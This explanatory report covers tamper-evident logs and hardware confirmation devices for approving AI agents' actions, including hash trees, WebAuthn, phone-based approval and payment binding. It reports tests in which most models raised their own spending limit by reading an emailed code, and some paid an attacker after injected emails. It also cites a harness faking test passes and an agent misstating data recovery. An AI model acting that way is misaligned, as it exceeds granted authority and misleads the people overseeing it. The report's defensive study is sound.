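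Their log is a tree of hashes. The logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry. Each time the logger adds an entry, it signs and publishes the new root, and auditors keep the signed roots.

Auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. In a log of four entries, the logger proves that it contains the manager's approval by supplying that entry, the hash of its neighbor, and the combined hash of the other two. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the signed root. An incremental proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order, so a logger who has rewritten an old entry cannot produce one.

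Each level of the tree halves the work, so proofs stay small. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million events, whereas they estimate that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

A company gains very little by keeping its agent's log in a hash tree if nobody checks the proofs. If the log's operator knows that nobody will audit an entry, the operator can change it undetected. Crosby and Wallach conclude that such a log is not tamper-evident, and they require at least one incorruptible auditor.

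Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree to log certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, so that anyone can look for certificates issued to the wrong party. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), acknowledges that hash trees alone don't stop a log's operator from showing different versions of the log to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so an auditor who sees only one finds nothing wrong. Auditors can catch this only by comparing the roots they received.

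*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that most proposed systems relied on auditors exchanging roots, but that the few existing methods were not ready for near-term use. Exchanging roots is easier for a company with one log and two auditors, because the auditors can compare them by phone.

### Storage beyond the agent's reach

Moving the log can also work without elaborate cryptography. These are the main arrangements.

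| Arrangement | Why an intruder on the agent's host cannot rewrite old entries | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once disk or printer | The medium accepts new data but no changes | Someone can still remove or destroy it |
| Cloud storage with a retention lock | The storage service refuses deletion until a set date | The lock is no more independent than the account that sets it |
| One-way network link | The hardware carries data only towards the log, so no command can travel that way and return an answer | The sender gets no acknowledgment, so only a gap in the numbering reveals a lost entry |
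| Log server under another administrator | Rights on the agent's host don't extend to the server | A shared password or sign-in system can open both machines |

None of these can verify that an entry is true. They preserve whatever they receive, including false entries from a host that an attacker already controls.

Separate administration is often the cheapest of the four, and it directly addresses the risk that a privileged user will alter the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain can reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. If one team runs both the agent and the log server, moving the log to that server doesn't change who can alter it.

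Several recent designs apply these methods to agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), Kodathala's earlier gateway, chains every authentication result and tool decision, and provides the latest hash for operators to store in a locked bucket or a public log. Permanent logs accumulate personal data that a company may have to erase, so the chain covers fingerprints of the content rather than the encrypted content itself. The gateway can therefore erase old content and still prove that each decision took place. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a hash tree.

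*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines forward security with outside witnesses. The proposed authenticator is a program outside the agent's sandbox that signs the agent's requests to services, using keys in secure hardware. Whenever it signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, the person whose authority the agent was using, the action, the target and the outcome. It signs these records with a separate evidence key that the agent never has, and it regularly replaces that key in a forward-secure way. Each signed request also includes the latest hash in the chain, so every service the agent uses holds some evidence about the log. If the agent pays a supplier and then books a flight, the bank and the airline each hold a hash that the company's administrator cannot edit.

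Ganesan says that an administrator who stopped the authenticator would leave a provable gap, because the authenticator regularly sends a signed signal that it is running. The design protects less well against an administrator who leaves the authenticator running, because it relies on a software check to recognize which process is asking for a signature. Ganesan concedes that an administrator can defeat that check, which could produce validly signed records of requests that the agent never made. Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of how well the design works.

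### Events that never reach the log

All of these methods protect entries that have already been recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, guarantees the integrity of recorded events but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

Agent software can omit log entries even without an attacker. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for a single call, but left both the reply and the refusal out of the saved record. For this reason, or because the harness rejected an argument in a call, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked calls that the model had made, though all 19 records looked complete.

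Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain would reveal that a record was false when the harness wrote it. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and altered the program to leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

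Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original versions separately. The best-performing language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human annotators, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that stronger seals can't solve the problem. Suppose that in one version of March, the agent makes two payments, and a person approves both. In another version, it makes the same two payments, plus a third that nobody approved, and leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same result for both. A rule that never makes a mistake therefore cannot certify that a person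 approved every payment in March. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because both logs would pass verification.

Proving that something went wrong takes much less evidence. If the bank's statement shows a payment by the agent and a complete list of approvals has no match for it, that single payment disproves the claim. Both results depend on Zhao's assumption that outside parties, such as the bank, record events accurately.

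The remedy for missing entries is therefore a second record kept by someone else. Payments usually have one already in the bank's statement, but for actions inside a computer, someone has to create it. Dai and colleagues ran a logging process outside the harness that recorded its messages to the model and its effects on files and programs, two points the harness could not avoid. They fixed the comparison rules before collecting a new set of 84 runs, then tested the rules on 66 altered records and found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, they found no false additions. They found omissions in 15 of those records, and these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

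The second point of observation, the record of the programs that ran, was needed when the researchers made a harness report failing tests as passing to both the model and the log. The record of the harness's messages contained the same false reports, but the record of programs still showed the failures, and the comparison caught all 11 cases. The experiments covered short coding tasks with five harnesses, and the comparison relies on an honest operator for the outside record. To check this, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

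These results are also relevant to an agent's account of its actions. The Replit agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, and UT Austin's slides give the general rule that an agent's report is not evidence.

### What a true entry leaves open

Even when a log is complete and unaltered, an approval entry establishes only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account. Zhao works through a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation under a user's name, and the mail server's records show that the email was sent. But the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions and keeps its own list of them, has no record of a permission covering that email. Although the log entry is accurate, Zhao concludes that the email broke the firm's policy.

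A matching permission that named the recipient and the attachment would change the verdict, because the record would then come from a party other than the agent. It still would not show what the user understood, which, according to Zhao, no record can show.

An entry can also be too vague to be useful. Zhao examined a draft IETF standard for managing agents' identities, which requires tamper-evident audit records. Each record must include the action the agent requested, but the draft doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent a payment, without the account number that would show whether the money went to the supplier or a thief.

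European law is even less specific. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. After an amendment in July 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an agent that only pays invoices probably would not count.

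Zhao objects that Article 12 requires records without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. An operator could therefore keep the required logs and still be unable to show that a person approved a given action. Technical standards may eventually add detail. In September 2026, one international and one European standard on AI logging were close to final.

### Whether altered logs call for a physical button

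Privileged users can alter ordinary logs, but this is a weak argument for a physical button. A log records an event after it happens, so by the time an auditor finds the entry for account 7725, the money has gone. The IETF's Certificate Transparency standard states that its logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance". A log helps prevent harm only if something acts on it. A program that watches the log could halt the agent after the second of five $960 payments, and Google's Chrome browser checks that certain certificates are in a known log before accepting them. In both cases an enforcement point, the program or the browser, stops the harm using information from the log.

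The company can also guard against tampering without a button, by sending entries to a server that another administrator controls and giving the latest hashes to an outside party. A button would not protect the log, because an administrator can still delete the entry that records the finance manager's press.

A confirmation device can add a receipt. When the manager approves a payment, the device uses its private key to sign a fingerprint of the payment. Only the device can make that signature, so it is stronger evidence than a receipt made with a shared secret key, which anyone able to check it could also have forged. *aiAuthZ* used shared-key receipts, which Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge could not prove anything to a third party. In their later gateway, a key on the user's phone signs each approval.

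An administrator who wants to blame the finance manager for the payment to account 7725 can add a line with her name to an ordinary log. If the system uses receipts, the administrator needs her device's signature on that exact payment, which the administrator cannot produce. An administrator could still delete a receipt to make a payment that she did approve look unauthorized, but the manager or the bank can guard against this by keeping a copy. If the bank also refuses to pay without a receipt, a payment that lacks one shows that someone got around the rule.

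The receipt identifies the signer only if the list linking public keys to people is accurate. An administrator who controls the list can register a new key under the manager's name and use it to sign any request, so someone else has to keep the list, as with the log. Kodathala and colleagues add that a valid signature shows that the user's device signed the request, but the claim that she saw the request also depends on the display having shown it accurately.

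A receipt doesn't require a button. One signed with a key on any machine outside the log administrator's control would be just as hard for that administrator to forge. But requiring a button press for each signature adds evidence that a user was present, since a program could otherwise have obtained the signature alone.

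## How a physical confirmation device works

A signature is good evidence that someone was present only if nothing except the button can start it. Device makers therefore connect the button directly to the chip that holds the key, so that software on the computer cannot produce the signal that starts the signature.

Suppose the finance manager has such a device on her desk, with a small screen and one button. When she registered it, the payment service stored the public key that matches the private key in the device's chip. The agent now asks for the $4,800 transfer, and the confirmation goes like this:

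1. The payment service writes a request containing the amount, the account number and a challenge, which is a random number it uses only once.
2. The request travels to the device through the manager's computer, which the agent may control.
3. The device shows the amount and account number on its screen, and the chip waits.
4. The manager presses the button, which sends an electrical signal to the chip.
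5. The chip signs the whole request, including the challenge, with its private key.
6. The signature travels back through the computer. The payment service checks it against the stored public key and the request it sent, and pays only if they match.

Messages pass through the agent's computer on their way to and from the device, but this gives the agent little power over payments. If the agent changes the account number on the way to the device, the signature won't match the request the payment service sent. If it submits a signature from last week's payment, the signature won't match the current challenge. The agent can discard messages, but this only stops payments.

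Passkeys and security keys follow a similar sequence under Web Authentication (WebAuthn), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a service sends a challenge to an authenticator, the device or program that holds the key, and the signed reply returns by the same route with a signature counter. Ganesan's proposed agent authenticator uses a similar counter to help detect copied keys, because a counter that fails to rise suggests that someone is using a second copy. WebAuthn differs mainly at steps 3 and 4, because its authenticators need neither their own screen nor a physical button.

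### Apple's link from the button to the chip

Recent iPhones, iPads and Macs have a direct connection of this kind to the Secure Enclave, a small processor separate from the main one, with its own startup code and region of encrypted memory. The Secure Enclave checks an authentication tag whenever it reads that memory, and if a tag is wrong, it accepts no more requests until the system restarts. Apple designed it to protect data even when an attacker controls the kernel of the main operating system (Apple, 2026).

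Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave processor. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user double-presses the side button to confirm an action. On devices with Touch ID, the user scans a fingerprint instead. Every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple silicon has the link. Apple uses it to confirm Apple Pay transactions and to finish pairing a Magic Keyboard with a fingerprint sensor.

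The double press goes to the Secure Enclave without involving the operating system or the main processor, whereas other software may be able to imitate an ordinary tap on a "Pay" button. Apple says it designed the link so that "even software running with root privileges or in the kernel can't spoof" the confirmation. (Root privileges are full administrator rights.) Apple is describing its own product, but there is good reason to believe the claim because the signal bypasses the operating system, where a program could falsify it.

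The link protects only the button press, so it does not establish that the prompt telling Apple's users to double-press is accurate. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that software can control any display on a phone. An attacker who controlled the screen could therefore show the manager one request while the chip waited to approve another, and her genuine press would approve the second.

### What a touch, a PIN or a face proves

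WebAuthn's latest version, Level 3, became a W3C Recommendation on 25 August 2026. A signed reply has separate flags for user presence and user verification. Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean* that the presence test is an interaction with the authenticator, typically a touch. Verification may involve a PIN, a password or a biometric check such as a fingerprint, and the flag alone does not show which was used.

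If a finance manager leaves her security key plugged in while she is at lunch, a colleague can pass the user presence check by touching it. User verification would stop a colleague who doesn't know her PIN. A service that wants this protection must require it, because WebAuthn by default only requests verification where possible.

Both flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. W3C allows authenticators to be separate devices, secure chips inside a computer, or software on an ordinary computer. An agent that controls the manager's machine could run a false authenticator that sets both flags with nobody present, if it could get the payment service to register that authenticator's key. To guard against this, the service needs attestation, which is a signed statement that a key was made inside a particular kind of device and that can be traced to a manufacturer.

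NIST's identity guidelines SP 800-63B-4, published in July 2025, describe a related concept called authentication intent. A process demonstrates intent if it requires the person to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button on the authenticator or reinserting it. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge.

A face scan may not count as evidence of intent, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while she is doing something else. In that case, NIST requires an additional explicit step, such as tapping "a software or physical button". An agent that can operate the phone can tap the software button but not the physical one. NIST also accepts typing a code from an authenticator as evidence of intent, but a program that can read the code can also type it.

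Biometric checks can accept the wrong person. NIST allows a false match rate of up to 1 in 10,000, measured with impostors who don't try to imitate the owner. It also warns that biometric traits are not secrets, since someone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. NIST therefore permits biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, and requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative.

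Even if presence, verification and intent are all genuine, they show only that the manager deliberately responded to a prompt. Gervais notes that intending to authenticate is different from approving a specific business action. The manager might have thought she was signing in, or paying account 3310 when the request named account 7725.

### Four properties of a confirmation device

Breckenridge and colleagues, who proved that no protocol can work if a person reaches the service only through a computer the agent controls, also worked out what an additional device must do. They describe devices by four properties:

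- The display is trusted if the agent cannot show the person a false request that appears to come from the device. It is private if the agent cannot read it. Either can help.
- The input is trusted if software can neither operate nor imitate it.
- The key is attested if the service can verify that a genuine device generated it.
- The key is encumbered if the device's owner cannot extract it.

They then prove that secure approval is possible if and only if the device meets two conditions. First, either the device must be able to show the person something the agent can't read, or she must be able to tell the device something the agent can't forge. Second, either the service must be able to send the device something the agent can't read, or the device must be able to send the service something the agent can't forge. If either condition fails, the agent can imitate one of the honest parties.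 The researchers also give a protocol that works when both conditions hold.

There are three ways to meet the condition between the person and the device.

The manager's desk device has a trusted button and a trusted display. It needs both because pressing the button signals approval but doesn't show her what she is approving. If the agent controls the display, it can show her a payment to account 3310 while the device holds a request to pay account 7725, and pressing the button will approve the fraudulent payment.

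A trusted keypad works even if the display is not trusted. The manager types the payment details into the device herself, which signs only what she typed. An agent that altered the display could confuse her but could not change the account number she entered.

A device with a private display can work without trusted input. It shows the request with a fresh random code, and the user types both into her ordinary computer. The agent can't read the device's screen, so it can't supply the code before she does, and the code is valid only for that request. If the agent shows her a false request with a made-up code, that code won't match any in the device's memory.

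A trusted display that the agent can read is not enough by itself. If a phone shows the manager an accurate request but accepts a tap on the screen as confirmation, an agent that can operate the phone can confirm the request itself.

In practice, attestation assures the service that the key being registered belongs to the device. Without this assurance, the agent could generate its own key during registration and present it as the manager's, and the service could not detect the substitution. A bank could get the same assurance by recording each device's public key before giving the device to a customer.

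An owner who can extract the key might give it to the agent to avoid being asked to confirm its actions. Breckenridge and colleagues call an arrangement strong if it would still work with such an owner, and weak if it works only with an honest one. In both cases, they assume the service has already established whose device it is. Attestation can show that a key is in a genuine device, but not whether that device belongs to the finance manager or someone else.

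### Which devices meet the conditions

Breckenridge and colleagues classified ten devices and methods by what the service can verify, so a product can fail even though it would protect a careful user.

| Device or method | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman WAU1.1, a USB token that banks and companies issue | Strong | It has its own screen and keypad, and an attested key that cannot leave its chip |
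| Ledger Nano X, a hardware wallet for cryptocurrency | Strong, with a purpose-built app | Its screen and buttons are outside the computer's control, and it can attest to a key held in its chip |
| Ledger Flex or Stax | Strong, with a purpose-built app | The secure chip controls the touchscreen, which can also act as a keypad |
| Ledger Nano X with a key derived from the recovery seed | Weak | The owner has the seed, a backup from which software can rebuild the key |
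| Countersign, the researchers' phone prototype | Strong, if the phone's operating system is intact | Attestation covers the app and key, and approval requires a biometric check |
| Security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey | Fails | The computer determines what the person sees before touching the key |
| World app, which issues proofs that a user is a unique human | Fails | The user approves with a screen tap, which software can imitate |
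| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Fails | The service cannot verify that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Fails | The code doesn't identify a request, and the agent may be able to copy the secret behind it during setup |
| Texted or emailed code | Fails | An agent with access to the messages can read and use the code |

The security key has a trusted input and an attested cryptographic key that nobody can extract. The only part it lacks is a display. It relies on the browser for protection against fake websites, because the browser identifies the requesting site to the device. This works well against a distant website, but an agent that controls the computer also controls the browser. The manager's touch then shows only that she approved some request, which the agent chose.

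The Talisman solves this within the WebAuthn standard. The service encodes the payment details in the challenge, the token shows them on its own screen, and the chip signs after the user enters her PIN on the token. The Ledger results are more hypothetical because they describe what the hardware could support with a purpose-built app. Ledger's existing apps don't provide this function.

Duo's result depends more than any other on the researchers' standard of proof. Duo's app is closed source, so they assumed in its favor that its signature covered the displayed request and required a biometric check. They also assumed that the service had disabled fallbacks such as texted codes. Duo still failed, because it authorizes registration with a code displayed on the computer, and third-party programs have registered in place of the real app. The service receives no evidence that Duo excludes them.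 If a company trusts Duo to check the keys and report approvals honestly, the Android version might qualify as strong.

Emailed codes also failed in an experiment. Nine of ten models raised their own spending limit in a commercial wallet from Circle, a cryptocurrency company, which protected the limit with a code sent to the owner's email. The researchers gave an agent access to the owner's inbox and asked it to pay three one-cent invoices under a daily limit of one cent. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that its payment exceeded the limit, requested a new limit of $5 a day, read the code from the inbox and paid all three invoices. It then told the user what it had done. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the limit in this test.

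In another test, the agent was asked only to summarize the inbox, which contained emails from an attacker posing as the owner. Five of the ten models raised the limit and paid the attacker in at least one run. The researchers deliberately gave the agent access to the inbox that received the codes, so the tests don't measure how common this setup is. But they show that getting past a check that relies on emailed codes takes no advanced hacking. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation against giving an agent unrestricted access to that inbox.

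### A phone as the confirmation device

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that people could use their existing phones to confirm actions. The service sends a request to the app, and the owner reads it and approves it with a biometric check. The phone then signs the exact text that the app displayed. The core logic is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each of the Android and iPhone apps.

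Because software controls a phone's display, the service has to check what software the phone is running. On Android, Google provides a signed verdict that the phone has an unmodified system with recent security patches, and that the app matches the version on Google Play. A separate certificate shows that the signing key is in secure hardware and requires a biometric check for every use. Countersign also blocks other apps from drawing over its approval screen. The display is trusted but not private, because accessibility services may still be able to read it.

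The biometric sensor sends its reading to secure hardware, much as Apple's side button does. But that hardware can establish only that the check succeeded, not what was on the screen. Only the app and the operating system link the manager's fingerprint to the payment she saw, so an attacker who took over the kernel could show her one payment and get her approval for another.

Countersign requests a new verdict from Google for every approval, but Android checks the integrity of its system only at startup. An attack on the kernel since the last restart could go unnoticed. The iPhone version requires more trust. Apple vouches for the app and its key but not for the operating system, so the service must assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's software restrictions). The service must also trust the app's report that the key requires a biometric check. It has no later check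 that would reveal a system compromised after registration.

NIST's caution about face scans also applies if Countersign accepts a face, because the owner might pass the check while looking at the phone for another reason. Requiring a deliberate act as well, such as Apple's double press, would prevent this, but Countersign relies on the biometric check alone.

These assumptions are reasonable for many uses, especially if the agent runs on a different machine from the phone. The researchers' "strong" rating still means less for Countersign than for a Talisman, because no general-purpose operating system controls the Talisman's screen. The researchers also note that Countersign depends continuously on Google and Apple, because an outage at either company would prevent new registrations on that company's phones.

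### Why Google abandoned a stronger design

Supported phones running Android 9 or later used to offer Android Protected Confirmation, a way to confirm an action without trusting the operating system. When an app requested a confirmation, the phone displayed the message through what Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* calls a Trusted UI. This interface ran in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from Android. According to KOC, a Taiwanese technology site, the user confirmed by double-pressing the power button. The phone then signed the displayed message so that a remote service could check it.

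The Android Open Source Project required manufacturers that offered the feature to assume that an attacker might control the kernel. They had to make sure that, while the prompt was on the screen, the kernel couldn't change the displayed text, imitate the user's response, or separate the response from the text. The feature therefore protected the connection between the text and the response, which Countersign leaves to the operating system.

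This design would have met both of Breckenridge and colleagues' conditions with an attested key that remained in the phone's secure hardware. Google's guide for app developers, *Android Protected Confirmation*, warned that the prompt did not keep its contents secret, but a trusted display doesn't need to be private if the button is also trusted. The hardware could establish that the message was on the screen and that someone confirmed it, but not that anyone read it. The guide overstated this when it said the signature showed with very high confidence that the user had read the message.

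Google deprecated Android Protected Confirmation for practical reasons. According to its developers' explanation, preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, phone makers had to maintain a large amount of device-specific code inside the trusted execution environment and could not share a single implementation. Few app developers used the feature, preferring alternatives such as keys that require the user to authenticate. Google's developers acknowledged that these alternatives were "less secure than Trusted UI" but more widespread.

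KOC reported in 2024 that only Google's Pixel phones supported Trusted UI. An app developer would have had to build a second approval method for users of other phones, which probably made supporting Trusted UI hard to justify. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring back something equivalent, now that people need to approve the actions of AI agents.

### Confirmation products for agents

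In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, promoted a combined system for approving agents' actions. IBM says its agents carry out routine actions automatically, while a policy engine stops those that need approval. Auth0's software then sends the responsible person a request through a separate channel, with details of the action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor. For the riskiest actions, that person must also tap a YubiKey. IBM claims this proves that "a specific, verified human authorized the action".

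The tap proves only that someone is present, so identifying a specific person also requires a PIN or another form of verification. The YubiKey's lack of a screen is a bigger problem, because the person has to read the request on another device. If Auth0's request arrives on a phone that the agent can't operate, she has a good chance of seeing an accurate description of the transfer. If she reads it on the laptop where the agent runs and taps a key plugged into it, the agent may be able to change what she sees. The system's value depends heavily on which device displays the request and on whether the YubiKey's signature covers the transfer details.

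HYPR, which sells passwordless sign-in systems, launched AgentPass in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, the system connects each agent to a human supervisor and sends the agent's requests through a gateway. The gateway keeps the real credentials and gives the agent short-lived tokens, each for one tool. The supervisor approves sensitive actions with a passkey that follows FIDO2, the set of standards that includes WebAuthn.

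A passkey can be stored on a security key, on a phone, or in software on the supervisor's computer, and what an approval proves depends greatly on which of these is used. Some passkeys sync between their owner's devices, so a copy of the key could end up on the machine where the agent runs. A company that wants strong confirmation would have to specify which authenticators it accepts and require attestation.

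The same article describes x401, a system from the identity company Proof that works with ChatGPT. When a participating service asks for approval, the agent presents the action to the user, who authorizes it biometrically. Proof says that a hardware-protected key then signs evidence of the user's identity and the approved terms, which the service can verify. If the user sees only what the agent presents, the evidence might accurately record terms that she never read. A separate display of the signed terms in Proof's wallet would solve this if the agent could not alter it.

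| Property | IBM, Auth0 and Yubico | HYPR AgentPass | Proof x401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted or private display | Not on the YubiKey; depends on where the request appears | Depends on the supervisor's device | Doubtful if only the agent presents the request |
| Input that software cannot operate | Yes, the touch on the key | Yes with a security key; uncertain with a software passkey | Depends on the biometric sensor |
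| Attested key | Supported by YubiKeys, if the service checks | Depends on the passkey and on what the company requires | Claimed to be verifiable, but this depends on what the evidence attests |
| Key the owner cannot extract | Yes | Not with a synced passkey | Depends on the protection hardware provides |

None of the three descriptions shows that its system has all four properties, though a careful buyer could configure some of these systems to come closer. HYPR's gateway also shows that a good approval method needs an enforcement point. AgentPass can detect coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on Macs and Windows computers, but at launch it could route and block their traffic only on Macs. On Windows 11 it mainly reported what they did, so a coding agent using its own credentials could act without the supervisor being asked to approve with a passkey.

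## Tying the confirmation to the exact action

A press on a confirmation device means only "yes." It doesn't include an amount or an account number, so something else has to connect it to a particular payment. Engineers call this connection binding. A bound approval is valid only for one exact action. The finance manager's desk device binds the approval to the payment by signing the whole request.

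Binding doesn't help a manager who has read a false description, because her signature is tied to a payment she never saw. The display must also follow a rule known as "what you see is what you sign", which requires it to show signers exactly what their signatures cover. Kodathala and colleagues note that this rule fails whenever the party that controls the display benefits from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed.

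Banks faced this problem well before AI agents, because malware on a customer's computer could display one transfer and submit another. In 2008, IBM's research laboratory in Zurich presented the Zurich Trusted Information Channel, a USB stick with a small screen and buttons. The stick opened an encrypted connection to the bank through the customer's computer, which relayed data it could not read. The bank sent back the details of the transfer it had received over this connection. The stick displayed them, and the customer pressed a button to confirm or cancel. Malware could still change the account number before it reached the bank, but the customer would see the changed number on the stick.

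### The European rule for payments

European law later made binding compulsory for many online payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must often apply strong customer authentication, a check that combines at least two of something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. The check produces an authentication code. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it.

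A thief who intercepts an ordinary six-digit code can use it for any transfer. If the code is dynamically linked to a payment of $4,800 to account 3310, it won't work for account 7725. Article 4 also requires the bank to accept each code only once, so the thief can't reuse it for a second payment to 3310.

The regulation also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees throughout the process, but it doesn't require them to provide a separate device. When the payer authenticates on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, Article 9 requires the bank to limit the damage if that device is compromised, for example by running the sensitive steps in a separate secure environment and checking that nobody has altered the software.

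Gervais argues that the same logic should apply to agents and cites W3C's draft standard Secure Payment Confirmation as a second precedent. The browser displays the payment details, and the bank checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. This check catches a merchant who gives the browser one amount and the bank another, but it offers much less protection against an agent that controls the browser.

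An approval of an agent's action has to cover every detail that affects the outcome. The amount and payee describe a payment reasonably well, but they can't describe an action such as deleting a database.

### One invoice from request to payment

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway keeps credentials on a machine the agent cannot reach, and its method of binding approvals works for any tool call. Suppose the agent asks the gateway to send $4,800 to account 3310.

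The gateway first puts the request into a standard form, because one program might write the amount as 4800 and another as 4800.00, and the two versions would have different hashes although they mean the same thing. It puts email addresses in lower case and replaces abbreviated file paths with full ones. It rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't list, and it accepts only one amount per request. The standard form doesn't include the agent's explanation for the payment.

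If Δ is the request in standard form, the gateway stores Δ and computes its hash:

*h* = H(Δ)

It then uses *h* to make the challenge that the manager's phone will sign:

*c* = H(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

Here *id* identifies this approval, *n* is a random number used once, and *g* is the hash of any standing permission the manager grants at the same time, which is empty in this case. (The real formula also includes a fixed label.) This challenge depends on Δ, unlike the challenge in an ordinary passkey sign-in, so a standard passkey signature also serves as a signature on the payment.

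The manager's phone gets the request directly from the gateway and displays it. When she approves, the phone signs *c* and the gateway verifies the signature. When the agent returns with the approval's identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ, never a new copy from the agent. Holding a request adds about 3.5 milliseconds of computing and verifying the signature adds about 3.4, not counting network delays or the manager's thinking time.

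The outcome of a fraudulent change depends on when and where it happens.

| Where account 3310 becomes 7725 | Result |
|---|---|
| In the agent's original request | The gateway stores 7725 and the phone shows 7725, so the manager has to notice |
| In a copy the agent submits after she approves | The hash differs from *h*, so the gateway reports a mismatch and pays nobody |
| In another request that reuses her approval | The gateway refuses, because it has marked the approval as used |
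| In the company's supplier file, if the request names only the supplier | The hash stays the same, and the money goes to 7725 |

As the last row shows, a hash protects the supplier's name from alteration, but not the account the name refers to. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar trick with files, in which someone swaps a link after approval so that the approved path leads to a different file. The swap worked every time against an approval that covered only a session, and never against their gateway, which works out where links lead. The payment system should likewise look up the account number before the manager sees the request, then display and hash the number itself.

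The display must also identify the payee by the same detail that the hash uses. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, binds a payment to the payee's identifier. But its sample approval card shows a name the merchant chose, so two different payees can look the same on the screen.

In the tests, approvals that covered only a session let through every attempt to change a request after approval, reuse an approval or stretch a standing permission to a new recipient. The gateway, which binds each approval to an exact action, blocked them all. Kodathala and colleagues call this result expected, because binding removes the attacker's option instead of making it less likely to work. Google's protocol and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also rejected changed requests, so the method doesn't depend on one team's design. Developers still can't assume that their software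 binds approvals, since half of the agent-runtime mechanisms in the earlier audit failed on this point.

### Approvals that cover several actions

The European regulation lets a company approve a batch of payments at once, provided the code is specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose a batch contains $4,800 for the supplier and $200 for a caterer. If someone swaps the two amounts, the caterer would receive $4,600 too much, but the total and the payees stay the same, so the batch clause as written does not clearly make the code invalid. The swap would change a hash of the complete list.

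Kodathala and colleagues' gateway lets the user tick "allow similar" when approving a request. The gateway writes the terms of this standing permission itself, and their hash is the *g* in the signed challenge. Recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed. The amount may vary up to a cap, and the permission has limits on its total value, number of uses and lifetime.

The researchers tested this option on simulated approvers in a scenario where the agent tried to extend a permission for status emails to a new recipient. The option reduced the attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero for an approver programmed to read the main details but sometimes miss one. It raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for a careless approver, who sometimes approves without reading, because one careless approval also covered the later uses.

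### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked the gateway's design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a security protocol or finds an attack on it. In their model, the agent chooses every request, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. They proved that if a payment runs under an approval, the person approved that payment beforehand. The proof rests on three assumptions:

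1. The person decides from the trusted part of the request, not from the agent's explanation.
2. Only the holder of the device can register a user's first key.
3. The page that asks the phone for a signature displays the same request that it submits for signing.

The researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack in each case. Without the first, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person believes it. Without the second, the agent registers its own key for a user who has none, then approves its own requests. Without the third, the page shows one payment but gets a signature on another.

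A signed receipt proves that the user's device signed that exact hash if the assumption about registration holds. It proves that the user agreed to the payment only if all three assumptions hold. The model does not establish whether people read what they approve.

The assumption that the page accurately shows the action being signed is easy to overlook, because an ordinary passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it. In February 2025, attackers altered a trusted page so that it showed a different action from the one being signed, and stole about $1.5 billion.

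### The Bybit theft

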